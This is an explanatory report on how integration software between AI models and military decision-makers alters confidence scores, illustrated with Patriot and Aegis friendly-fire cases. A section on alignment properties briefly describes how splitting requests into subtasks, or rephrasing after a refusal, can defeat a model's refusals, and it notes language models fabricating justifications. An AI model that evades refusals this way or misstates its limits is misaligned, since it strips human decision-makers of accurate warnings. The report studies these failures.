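# How integration layers change what AI systems tell military and state decision-makers

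## What happens between a model's output and the person who decides

A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person who formally makes the decision. Such systems date from the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Developers now train models on large volumes of data instead, and these models pick out vehicles in drone video, search intercepted communications or draft briefings.

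In a military headquarters or a government agency, the person who decides rarely deals with an AI model directly. The software and procedures between the model's output and the person who acts on it make up the *integration layer*. The software selects the data the model receives, drops outputs below a certain score, ranks the rest, turns them into symbols on a map or sentences in a summary, and either raises an alert or doesn't. The company or government team that builds the layer is the *integrator*.

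*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) distinguishes between the developers who build a model, the integrators who fit it into existing systems and organisations, and the users who act on its output. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but the same division applies to targeting. Developers often know little about military work and users often know little about software, so integrators have to translate between them. They also have to make sure that users understand what the display shows and can query it. When something goes wrong, people commonly blame a design fault or user error and overlook the integrators.

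The roles can be split among different companies. Anthropic develops the language model Claude, which reportedly runs inside the Maven Smart System, the US military's map-based targeting and command platform from Palantir (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*). Thunderforge is a Pentagon project to prototype AI tools for joint planning and wargaming. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists the Defense Innovation Unit, a government office, as its lead and a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril as its builders. Users also do some of the integrating, for example when a watch officer removes a column from a display. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six defining functions of an AI decision-support system, one of which is letting users easily create their own dashboards, reports and workflows.

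People disagree about how much any of this matters. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Rosen and Anderson-Samways answer this kind of assurance by arguing that the system has already structured the choice before the human makes it. Both statements can be true, because a person can make every final decision while choosing only among the items that software puts on the screen, in the order and colours that somebody picked for it.

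### One detection, step by step

Take a truck parked beside a road. A drone has filmed it, and it may or may not carry a rocket launcher.

The truck enters the system only if someone has connected the drone's video feed. Integrators choose the inputs from the data they can get, and the military controls access to it. In the two planning tasks that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied, ammunition resupply and the scheduling of air missions, the main obstacle was that individual units kept much of the necessary data in slides and home-made spreadsheets. If the only record that the truck belongs to a construction firm is in a spreadsheet at another headquarters, that record won't affect any later step.

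Next the model assigns a score, say 0.12 for "rocket launcher". The developer answers for this number, having chosen the training images and the list of categories. (A detector with no category for construction equipment can't place the truck there.)

Someone has also chosen a threshold, the score above which an item is shown, labelled or acted on. The integrator usually supplies a default, which the military may change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised in 2025 that commanders prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that NATO officials at Naval Air Station Sigonella acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules. Two allies running the same model on the same video could therefore differ on whether our truck appears on the map.

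If the truck clears the threshold, it goes on a list. In the use case that Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch, analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians. The ranking formula has to weigh a likely but minor target against an unlikely but important one. Commanders set the priorities in words, and the integrator turns them into numerical weights. If an analyst has time for only ten of two hundred entries, the ranking works as a second threshold, though nobody may have thought of it as one.

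The next step is rendering, which turns the truck into a mark on a screen (such as a yellow box on a Maven map), a row in a table, or a sentence. Designers differ widely on how much of the score to keep at this step. A planning system proposed in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) shows confidence as green, yellow or red. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, would give the operator an estimate of the threat together with the chain of evidence behind it. Both are designs on paper. With only three colours, two trucks with quite different scores can look identical, while a chain of evidence keeps far more information but takes longer to read.

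Whether anyone looks at the mark may depend on an alert. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir advertises that its MetaConstellation platform, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors, sends automatic notifications when rules set by the user are met. An officer who sets a rule only for moving vehicles will not be notified about a parked truck.

The last step is approval. Military procedure determines who may approve and what that person must check, but the integrator chooses what they see on the approval screen. In the US Army's version of Maven, once a person approves, the system automatically sends target information and fire orders to artillery units.

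*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes the overall change as a shift in what staffs do. Machines do more of the sorting and correlating before information reaches staff officers, who spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means. Pfaff warns that this arrangement can give a headquarters a false picture when a model fails easily, when its data are skewed, or when staff officers take a probable answer for a certain one. The third failure depends heavily on the threshold, as some simple arithmetic shows.

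### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets, so the base rate (the share of objects that are real targets) is 1 percent. At a loose setting, the detector catches 90 percent of the real targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 objects. At a strict setting, it catches 60 percent of the real targets and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other objects.

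| | Loose cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets shown | 90 | 60 |
| Real targets missed | 10 | 40 |
| False items shown | 495 | about 50 |
| Share of shown items that are real | 15 percent | 55 percent |

The boxes on the screen look the same at either setting, but an officer who clicks on one at random has roughly a one-in-seven chance of finding a real target at the loose setting and a better than even chance at the strict one.

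In the first column, 85 percent of what the detector puts on the map is wrong, even though it catches nine targets in ten and errs on only one harmless object in twenty. Harmless objects outnumber targets 99 to 1, so even a small percentage of them is a large number. In an area where 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are targets, the same detector at the same loose setting shows 900 real items and 450 false ones, so 67 percent are correct. In an area with only 10 targets, it shows 9 real items and about 500 false ones, so less than 2 percent are correct. An officer given only the detection rate and the false-alarm rate from a test report cannot tell which of these maps is on the screen.

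### Calibration

A score of 0.12 helps only if it corresponds to something in the world. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and results: of the items marked 80 percent, about 80 percent turn out to be correct. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, put the condition for a yes-or-no classifier as follows, for every score s:

P(real target | score = s) = s

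Their oldest example is a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. The forecaster gave a 40 to 49 percent chance of rain 15 times, and it rained on 8 of those occasions, or 53 percent, so those forecasts were slightly too low. No single forecast could have revealed this, because calibration can be measured only over many cases with known outcomes. Weather services have such records, but armed forces often do not, because they may never learn what the truck they struck was carrying. For a decision to go to war, Müller and colleagues think it is impossible to establish that an AI system's advice failed, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

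A model's calibration also depends on the setting in which it is used. Suppose a developer trains and calibrates a detector on equal numbers of launchers and ordinary trucks. In that collection, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a launcher. If an integrator then connects the detector to a region where ordinary trucks outnumber launchers 99 to 1, the odds at the same score fall by a factor of 99, to 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8 percent. By the rule that Silva Filho and colleagues give for this case, the score would have to exceed 0.99 before the object was more likely a launcher than not. The correction is simple for anyone who knows the new base rate, but it assumes that launchers and trucks look the same as they did in training.

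When that assumption fails, the numbers can become meaningless. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021) describes an experimental Air Force target recogniser that was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. Simpson, the Air Force official who recounted the test, attributed the result to the wrong training data. The test is old and the system was experimental, so the result doesn't measure how well current detectors perform. But it shows that an integrator can inherit a misleading score from a model. A layer that passed this score on faithfully would have misled its users more than one that left it out.

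### The cost rule, and where the 12 percent goes

Given a calibrated probability, where should the cut-off lie? Decision theory has a standard answer, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Let p be the probability that an item is a real target. Flagging it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it unflagged risks a miss, with an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the first figure is smaller than the second, which happens when

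p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. The truck is at 12 percent, so the software puts it on the map. Given that weighting, flagging the truck is the right choice, because the expected loss is 0.88 units if it is flagged and 1.08 if it is ignored.

Suppose the map now marks the truck with a red symbol and the word "hostile". Suppose also that the model is perfectly calibrated, so 12 of every 100 trucks like this one carry launchers. The officer sees 100 red symbols and has no way of knowing that 88 are wrong. The integrator caused this by replacing the model's 12 percent estimate with a word; the model and the decision rule contain no errors.

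The ratio of nine to one is a value judgement. It came from somebody at the integrator or in the command, not from the model, and that person may not have noticed making it, because every cut-off on a calibrated score implies a ratio. A cut-off of 0.5 treats a missed launcher and a wrongly flagged truck as equally bad, even though it looks like the neutral choice. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains, in a medical context, that the advantage of calibrated scores is knowing how to move the cut-off when the harm from each kind of error or the mix of cases changes. Only people who know that the cut-off implies a ratio can use this advantage.

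The ratio also depends on what a flag leads to. If it sends a second drone for a closer look, a false alarm wastes only some flying time, and nine to one may even be too low. If it leads to a strike, a false alarm can kill the driver. Someone who considers a wrongful strike nine times worse than a missed launcher should require a probability above 90 percent before attacking. The probability can therefore be high enough to justify a second look at a truck but far too low to justify an attack. Trouble arises when a layer applies the cut-off for a second look but displays a label that people further along take to mean the truck has passed the cut-off for a strike.

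A decision-maker can also use the rule to choose between the two settings in the table. Loosening the cut-off adds 30 real targets and about 445 false items, or roughly 15 extra false alarms for each extra target. The loose setting is better only if a miss is considered at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At nine to one, the strict setting is better, even though it misses 40 targets out of 100. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each item can have its own threshold where the harm from a mistake differs from case to case. A truck next to a clinic would then need a higher probability than one in open desert. With a single setting for a whole region, a mistake counts as equally serious everywhere.

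Kreps proposes making such choices explicit. Armed forces and their allies would agree on common confidence bands, for instance immediate action at high confidence, human review at medium and further collection at low. Each recommendation would carry a record of the time, the model version, the threshold and the supporting evidence. The record is arguably more valuable than the bands, which don't show who chose the boundaries or how false alarms were weighed against misses. An investigator who has the threshold can work out the weighting it implies and ask who approved it.

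### Trusting too much and too little

People show automation bias when they rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject it more than they should.

The layer contributes to both, though researchers usually treat them as traits of the user or results of training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists the user interface among the causes of automation bias and finds that it contributes even among highly trained users such as pilots. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of the bias: errors of omission, where people fail to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong guidance. The threshold determines how many chances there are for each kind of error. In the table, the strict setting leaves 40 real targets unmarked, which people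 may then overlook, while the loose setting produces 495 false boxes, which they may act on.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are both defined relative to the accuracy of the output, and the accuracy of what the officer sees changes with the cut-off. An officer who has learned to believe about half the boxes has roughly the right amount of trust at the strict setting. If someone loosens the cut-off, the same habit becomes automation bias, even though neither the officer nor the model has changed. Tightening the cut-off would turn well-founded scepticism into algorithm aversion.

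### Four properties, and what it would take for them to survive

AI alignment is the effort to make models behave as their developers and users intend, and an alignment property is a trait they want a model's behaviour to keep. Four matter most here: calibrated doubt, honesty about limits, refusal of harmful requests, and openness to correction. A developer can test the model alone for these properties, but the results are little guide to how the assembled system will behave. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue that testing has concentrated on the technical artifact and neglected how it fits together with its operators. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) has at least formally recognised the difference. It announced frameworks that cover the model, its integration with people, its integration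 with other systems, and its use in operations as separate things to test.

Calibrated doubt means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An integration layer preserves it if the person who decides can tell a detection with a 12 percent chance of being a truck from one with a 90 percent chance, and if both figures are accurate for the place and time in question. The screen can show this confidence as a number, or as a word or colour if the user knows what range it covers. The information can be lost when the system applies a threshold to the model's outputs, ranks them or displays them, and improving the model will not fix a loss at those steps.

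A model is honest about its limits if it indicates when a question lies beyond its abilities or its data, and if it does not shade its answers to please. Language models often fall short of this even before anyone builds them into other software. CSET warns that they can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications. Pfaff writes that Scale AI's planning assistant Donovan cannot compute with distances and terrain, so it guesses when a military planner asks about movement rates. An honest model would attach a warning to its estimate, but the warning also has to stay with the estimate when software copies the figure into a table, a slide or an order, and tables seldom have a column for warnings.

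Refusal is when a model declines a request because of the harm it would do. The term hardly applies to image detectors, which return a score for whatever they receive. Refusal is also different from a usage policy, which is the developer's contractual limits on what customers may do with the model and so binds people, not software. For refusal to work through an integration layer, the model must receive enough of the request to recognise it, and the refusal must then stop the work or reach a person, instead of prompting the software to rephrase the question or try a different model. The Brazilian design makes the first condition hard to meet. A coordinating agent splits each request into subtasks and hands them to specialised agents, each with access to only part of the data and tools. This is sensible engineering, but an agent whose whole task is to sort twelve coordinates by distance from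 a road has no reason to refuse. Some commanders would no doubt welcome that, because they think legal judgement belongs to the chain of command and a tool that stops halfway through an operation is itself dangerous. In that case, the safeguard is the chain of command, and nobody should count the model's refusals as a second one.

Openness to correction means that people can change what a system concludes or does without the system working against them. For a bare model, this depends on how it responds when someone tells it that it is wrong. In a larger system, the correction also has to reach every place the original output has gone. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how staffs planning US air operations have kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different commands that were notoriously hard to synchronize. They warn that version errors risk civilian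 harm or fire on friendly forces. If an analyst rules the truck harmless and the model accepts this at once, another headquarters may still have yesterday's list with the truck on it. A shared database would remove the stale copy, but the correction would take full effect only if the analyst has permission to change the entry and the change also cancels any order already drafted from it.

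## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: friendly aircraft labelled as missiles

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a van where a small crew watches radar tracks on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles, killing three airmen.

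Patriot was older, rule-based automation with no learned model. Engineers had written criteria for each class of threat, and the computer compared every track with them. The case is good evidence about two choices in an integration layer, namely how broadly to define a category and what a crew sees and does when a track falls inside it. It is not evidence about what happens to a modern detector's confidence score before it reaches a screen, because in the published accounts a track either met the criteria or didn't, with no probability attached.

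The crew's role in a decision to fire depended on Patriot's operating mode. John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of the interception.

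### The loss of Tornado ZG710

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot was following the published speed and height for the return and had just begun to descend. The fullest public account of what happened next is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF board of inquiry that had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

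A Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile covered flight profile and other characteristics, and were based on the many such missiles available worldwide. The board called the criteria "very broad" and thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. As ZG710 started down towards the airfield, its flight profile met the criteria.

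Another criterion for classifying a track as hostile was the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Coalition aircraft used two relevant forms of IFF, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. ZG710 did not answer. Ground crew had checked its Mode 4 equipment before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. If that failure also disabled Mode 1, the missing codes would have made no difference to this aircraft, though the board still counted them as a contributory factor.

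The crew therefore saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, on a track with no IFF response. The missing response had already helped to produce the missile label, so anyone who took it as independent confirmation was counting the same evidence twice.

People outside the battery might have corrected the picture, but the battery could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The British board described this as "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without direct links to its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder if they had had a wider view of the airspace.

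According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds, and the two figures may measure different intervals. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's flight path changed. The symbol was provisional, but the Ministry of Defence summary mentions nothing on the display that would have shown the crew this.

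### The F-16 and the F/A-18

SpaceNews reported that, two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it. Nobody was killed or injured, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

Commanders wanted an extra check before any further launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. This left the system in automatic mode but unable to fire. The precaution played a part in the second fatal accident, on 2 April.

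Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when a battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile. Staff at the command centre also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected a missile too and concluded that it was itself the target. According to the official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

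Hawley gives a different account of the last seconds, in which electromagnetic interference between radars had created a false track and there was no missile. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the final approach, found no ballistic missile where the track had been, and homed in on White's aircraft. The Washington Post, by contrast, reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. The software treated an order to prepare as an order to engage because of a mode setting that the director either did not know about or forgot under pressure.

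The origin of the false track is less certain. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking one aircraft could generate a "ghost" missile. Postol calls this a guess, but it fits Hawley's explanation. If he is right, the same fault produced both batteries' reports, so the second did not confirm the first.

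### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two (18 percent) were mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

The board also counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of major combat, which it expressed as a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. (The exact ratio is nearer 4,600.) This is the same base-rate problem as in the truck and rocket launcher example, but far more extreme. If the criteria had mislabelled only one sortie in a thousand as a ballistic missile, the crews would have seen 41 false missiles and 9 real ones, and 82 percent of the missile symbols would have been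 wrong. For 99 percent to be right, the system could have mislabelled no more than about one sortie in 450,000.

Two wrongful shots in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500, which would look very good in a test report. The rate per observation is even lower, since some 60 Patriot batteries might each have seen the same aircraft, and the board put the possible observations in the millions. It concluded that with so many observations, even failures of very low probability could kill friendly crews.

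The calculation counts only the mistakes that ended in a launch, and in that respect it understates the problem. In an account preserved by the AI Incident Database, an embedded reporter described crews seeing ballistic missiles that were actually friendly aircraft or did not exist. In one command post, a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!"

Pooling the two kinds of missile also hides a difference between them. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the only object that US crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile was ZG710. A crew could have learned from experience to believe the ballistic-missile symbol, but it had no such grounds for believing the anti-radiation symbol, though both came from the same system and appeared on the same screen.

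Base rates also matter when judging the two batteries' agreement about the F/A-18. Suppose the odds that a given object is a missile start at 1 to 4,500, and a battery is 500 times more likely to report a missile when there is one than when there isn't. One report raises the odds to 1 to 9, or a probability of 10 percent. A second, independent report would raise it to about 98 percent, but if one fault produced both reports, the probability stays at 10 percent. The figure of 500 is invented, but the gap between the two results is large for any plausible value. A display that showed the two reports side by side as separate detections would have encouraged its users to assume the higher figure.

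Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons inspector at the Pentagon, suggested to SpaceNews that commanders tell Patriot crews which aircraft were likely to be flying over them. This would give crews the base rate, which the radar cannot measure and the symbol does not show.

### Why crews believed the symbol

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the branch had got into this position. He worried about what he called an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

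Hawley traced this trust in the system to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could. After the system's apparent success in 1991, Patriot culture came to emphasise "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training consisted largely of rote drills, which crews could pass without having to doubt a classification, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley did not blame the operators, who in his view did much as the Army had taught them.

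His evidence is a reconstruction, with no comparison group of crews who had learned to be sceptical. He also had a stake in the conclusion, because he had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army would have trouble with automatic mode. But the other inquiries reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board wrote that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and the RAF board found that training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm.

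In a mass ballistic missile attack, a crew that stops to question each symbol may be overwhelmed, and the Defense Science Board accepted that heavy attacks called for a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees that people can supervise too closely, but he objects to trusting the system equally in every situation. Iraq fired few missiles and the skies were very crowded, so false alarms were both likely and dangerous.

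### What the criteria caused and what they did not

American Forces Press Service reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found no negligence by the crew. The RAF board accepted that failure as only one of several contributory factors. The role of the criteria is clearer when the board's main findings are sorted by whether they affected the symbol or the decision to fire.

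| Factor | Effect on the symbol | Effect on the decision to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria | An ordinary descent fitted them | Only through the symbol |
| No Mode 4 reply | A reply would have prevented the classification | The crew had no sign of a friendly aircraft |
| Missing communications | Possibly kept the Mode 1 codes from the battery | The crew lacked the wider air picture |
| Doctrine and training | None | The crew fired before the track could change class |
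| Rules of engagement | None | Allowed the crew to fire on the classification |
| Aircraft routing | A different route might have avoided the battery | None |

The criteria explain why an aircraft in normal flight could look like a missile on the screen, but not why nobody questioned the symbol. A tighter definition might have missed an unusual weapon, but the broad one endangered friendly aircrews to protect the battery against missiles that Iraq was not known to possess. Raytheon's spokesman told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may well be true, and it doesn't contradict the RAF board's criticism of the design itself.

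IFF is harder to place, since its failure affected both columns. A working Mode 4 reply would have saved the Tornado whatever the criteria. But the Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An aircraft's failure to reply was therefore weak evidence that it was hostile. If 1 percent of sorties had failed to reply, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights, compared with nine missiles. McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado, argues more generally for examining how components interact as well as which one failed. In this case, an unreliable transponder interacted with a rule that treated a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

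The F/A-18 shootdown needs a different explanation, because tighter criteria might not have prevented it if the track itself was false. A false track can have all the characteristics of a real missile. The remaining safeguards were the command centre's judgement, which was weakened by two reports that probably had the same cause, and keeping the launchers on standby, which was undone by an ambiguous order.

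### What changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that war. Hawley thought the restriction was impractical against ballistic missiles, which can arrive before a crew gets permission to fire, and said it was lucky that Iraq launched no more of them. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

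British commanders responded to the failed transponder by recommending that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. The U.S. Army announced satellite radio links for battalion command posts and new software to identify, classify and correlate tracks. Such links remain a weak point elsewhere. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) attributes the loss of three US F-15Es, which Kuwaiti F/A-18s shot down this year, to a national air picture that was disconnected from the rest of the coalition's.

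The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over engagements, supported by new displays, software and training. The Army tried a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, to give decision-makers a fuller picture. Crews tested it with new software in 2006, and Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side, found training inadequate and wrongful engagements "still all-too-frequent". By 2017 instructors were teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to query a classification, but courses were not much longer than before. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

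## Two US cruisers, 1988 and 2024: correct data and a wrong picture

Aegis is the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It connects a long-range radar, computers that track every object the radar detects, and the displays and missile controls in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and narrowly missed another.

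In 2003, the Patriot crews fired at aircraft that their software had classified as missiles. Neither cruiser's software made that mistake. The computers on Vincennes had the airliner's altitude, speed and transponder code right, and the screens on Gettysburg marked the fighters as "unknown". People decided that the airliner was an attacking jet and that the fighters were cruise missiles. As with Patriot, the automation was rule-based, so neither incident shows how a crew would treat a confidence score. Together they are good evidence of what can happen when a screen leaves out a measurement, or when nobody can see that a sensor has failed.

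### An ordinary flight on the tapes

The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft. Two missiles hit the airliner seven minutes later. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. Its report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), bases its findings largely on the ship's magnetic tapes, which recorded the radar's measurements and the buttons most of the operators pressed.

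| | Aegis tapes, just before firing | What Vincennes reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Aircraft type | None | F-14 fighter |

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, observed the same climb. The record doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and the cruiser's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, so the code was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove that the aircraft was one.

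The airliner's first label came from a standing order for US ships in the Gulf to mark every track from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy". An operator applied it as the plane crossed the coast. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week used the region's airspace. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, had the order corrected after the shootdown.

The F-14 label came from the Remote Control Indicator, which displayed IFF replies from a chosen area. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His cursor moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the indicator collected replies stayed at Bandar Abbas because an operator had to move it by hand. The indicator showed a Mode II reply with a code the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor announced an F-14. Atmospheric conditions were carrying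 signals unusually far that day, and Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. The main computers, which attached each reply to a particular track, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

### What the screens left out

The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens that could show a track's position, course and speed, and a label of up to 24 characters, but not its altitude in real time. Soon after the supervisor's announcement, another operator added the label "F-14". The screens therefore showed the crew's mistaken guess but not the altitude, which Fogarty's report calls one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

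They also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, drawn slightly west of its true centre. The airliner was just over three miles from the centreline, well inside the corridor, but Rogers counted its distance from the line as a reason for suspicion.

Altitude did appear on a smaller text display at each console, together with course, speed, range, bearing and IFF codes. The inquiry's list of what this display showed includes no indication of whether the altitude was rising or falling. To tell that an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read the altitude twice and remember the first number.

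The airliner's track number also changed. Vincennes had numbered it 4474, while Sides sent it to the shared data network as 4131. Aegis correctly recognised that both tracks were the same aircraft and kept 4131. About three minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone on Vincennes who looked up the old number would have got the wrong aircraft's figures. One operator did call up 4474 for five seconds, when the friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 knots that Vincennes later reported for the airliner, though the crew member who recalled the 445 figure was not the operator who called up 4474.

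Fogarty found that no mix-up had occurred on the network, because no other aircraft had carried the number 4131. Somebody on board may still have looked up the old number, since the tapes could not show what Rogers and two of his senior officers did at their own consoles. But the matching speeds may be a coincidence, and they would not explain the reports of a descent.

### Did the crew reject a correct machine?

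Time reported in 1988 that the inquiry's leaked findings blamed the operators, not the machines. Crist made that case in detail in his endorsement of the report. The sailor serving as tactical information coordinator kept calling out a falling altitude while his console must have shown a rising one. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking his own display. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment": once the sailor was convinced he was tracking an F-14, he may have unconsciously distorted new information to fit.

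Crowe agreed that Aegis had worked as designed but wanted more "human engineering" on its displays. After visiting a mock-up, he and the Secretary of Defense thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe suggested marking tracks on the large screens as "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on those screens and to find a way to make the IFF collection area follow the selected track.

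The ship's radio warnings help test these explanations. As operators challenged the aircraft, they read out its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Each figure agreed with the computer's. The crew could evidently read the altitude and were not rejecting it, yet most of them did not realize from the numbers that the aircraft was climbing. One officer noticed it slowly rising. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

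The altitude reports reaching Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, some 20 seconds before he turned the firing key. Fogarty offers a mundane explanation for the errors after that. Range was falling while altitude rose, and both numbers were on the same small display, so the sailor may have confused them or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Some of the crew later remembered 7,800 feet, but the airliner reached that height only as it fell towards the sea after the missiles hit it.

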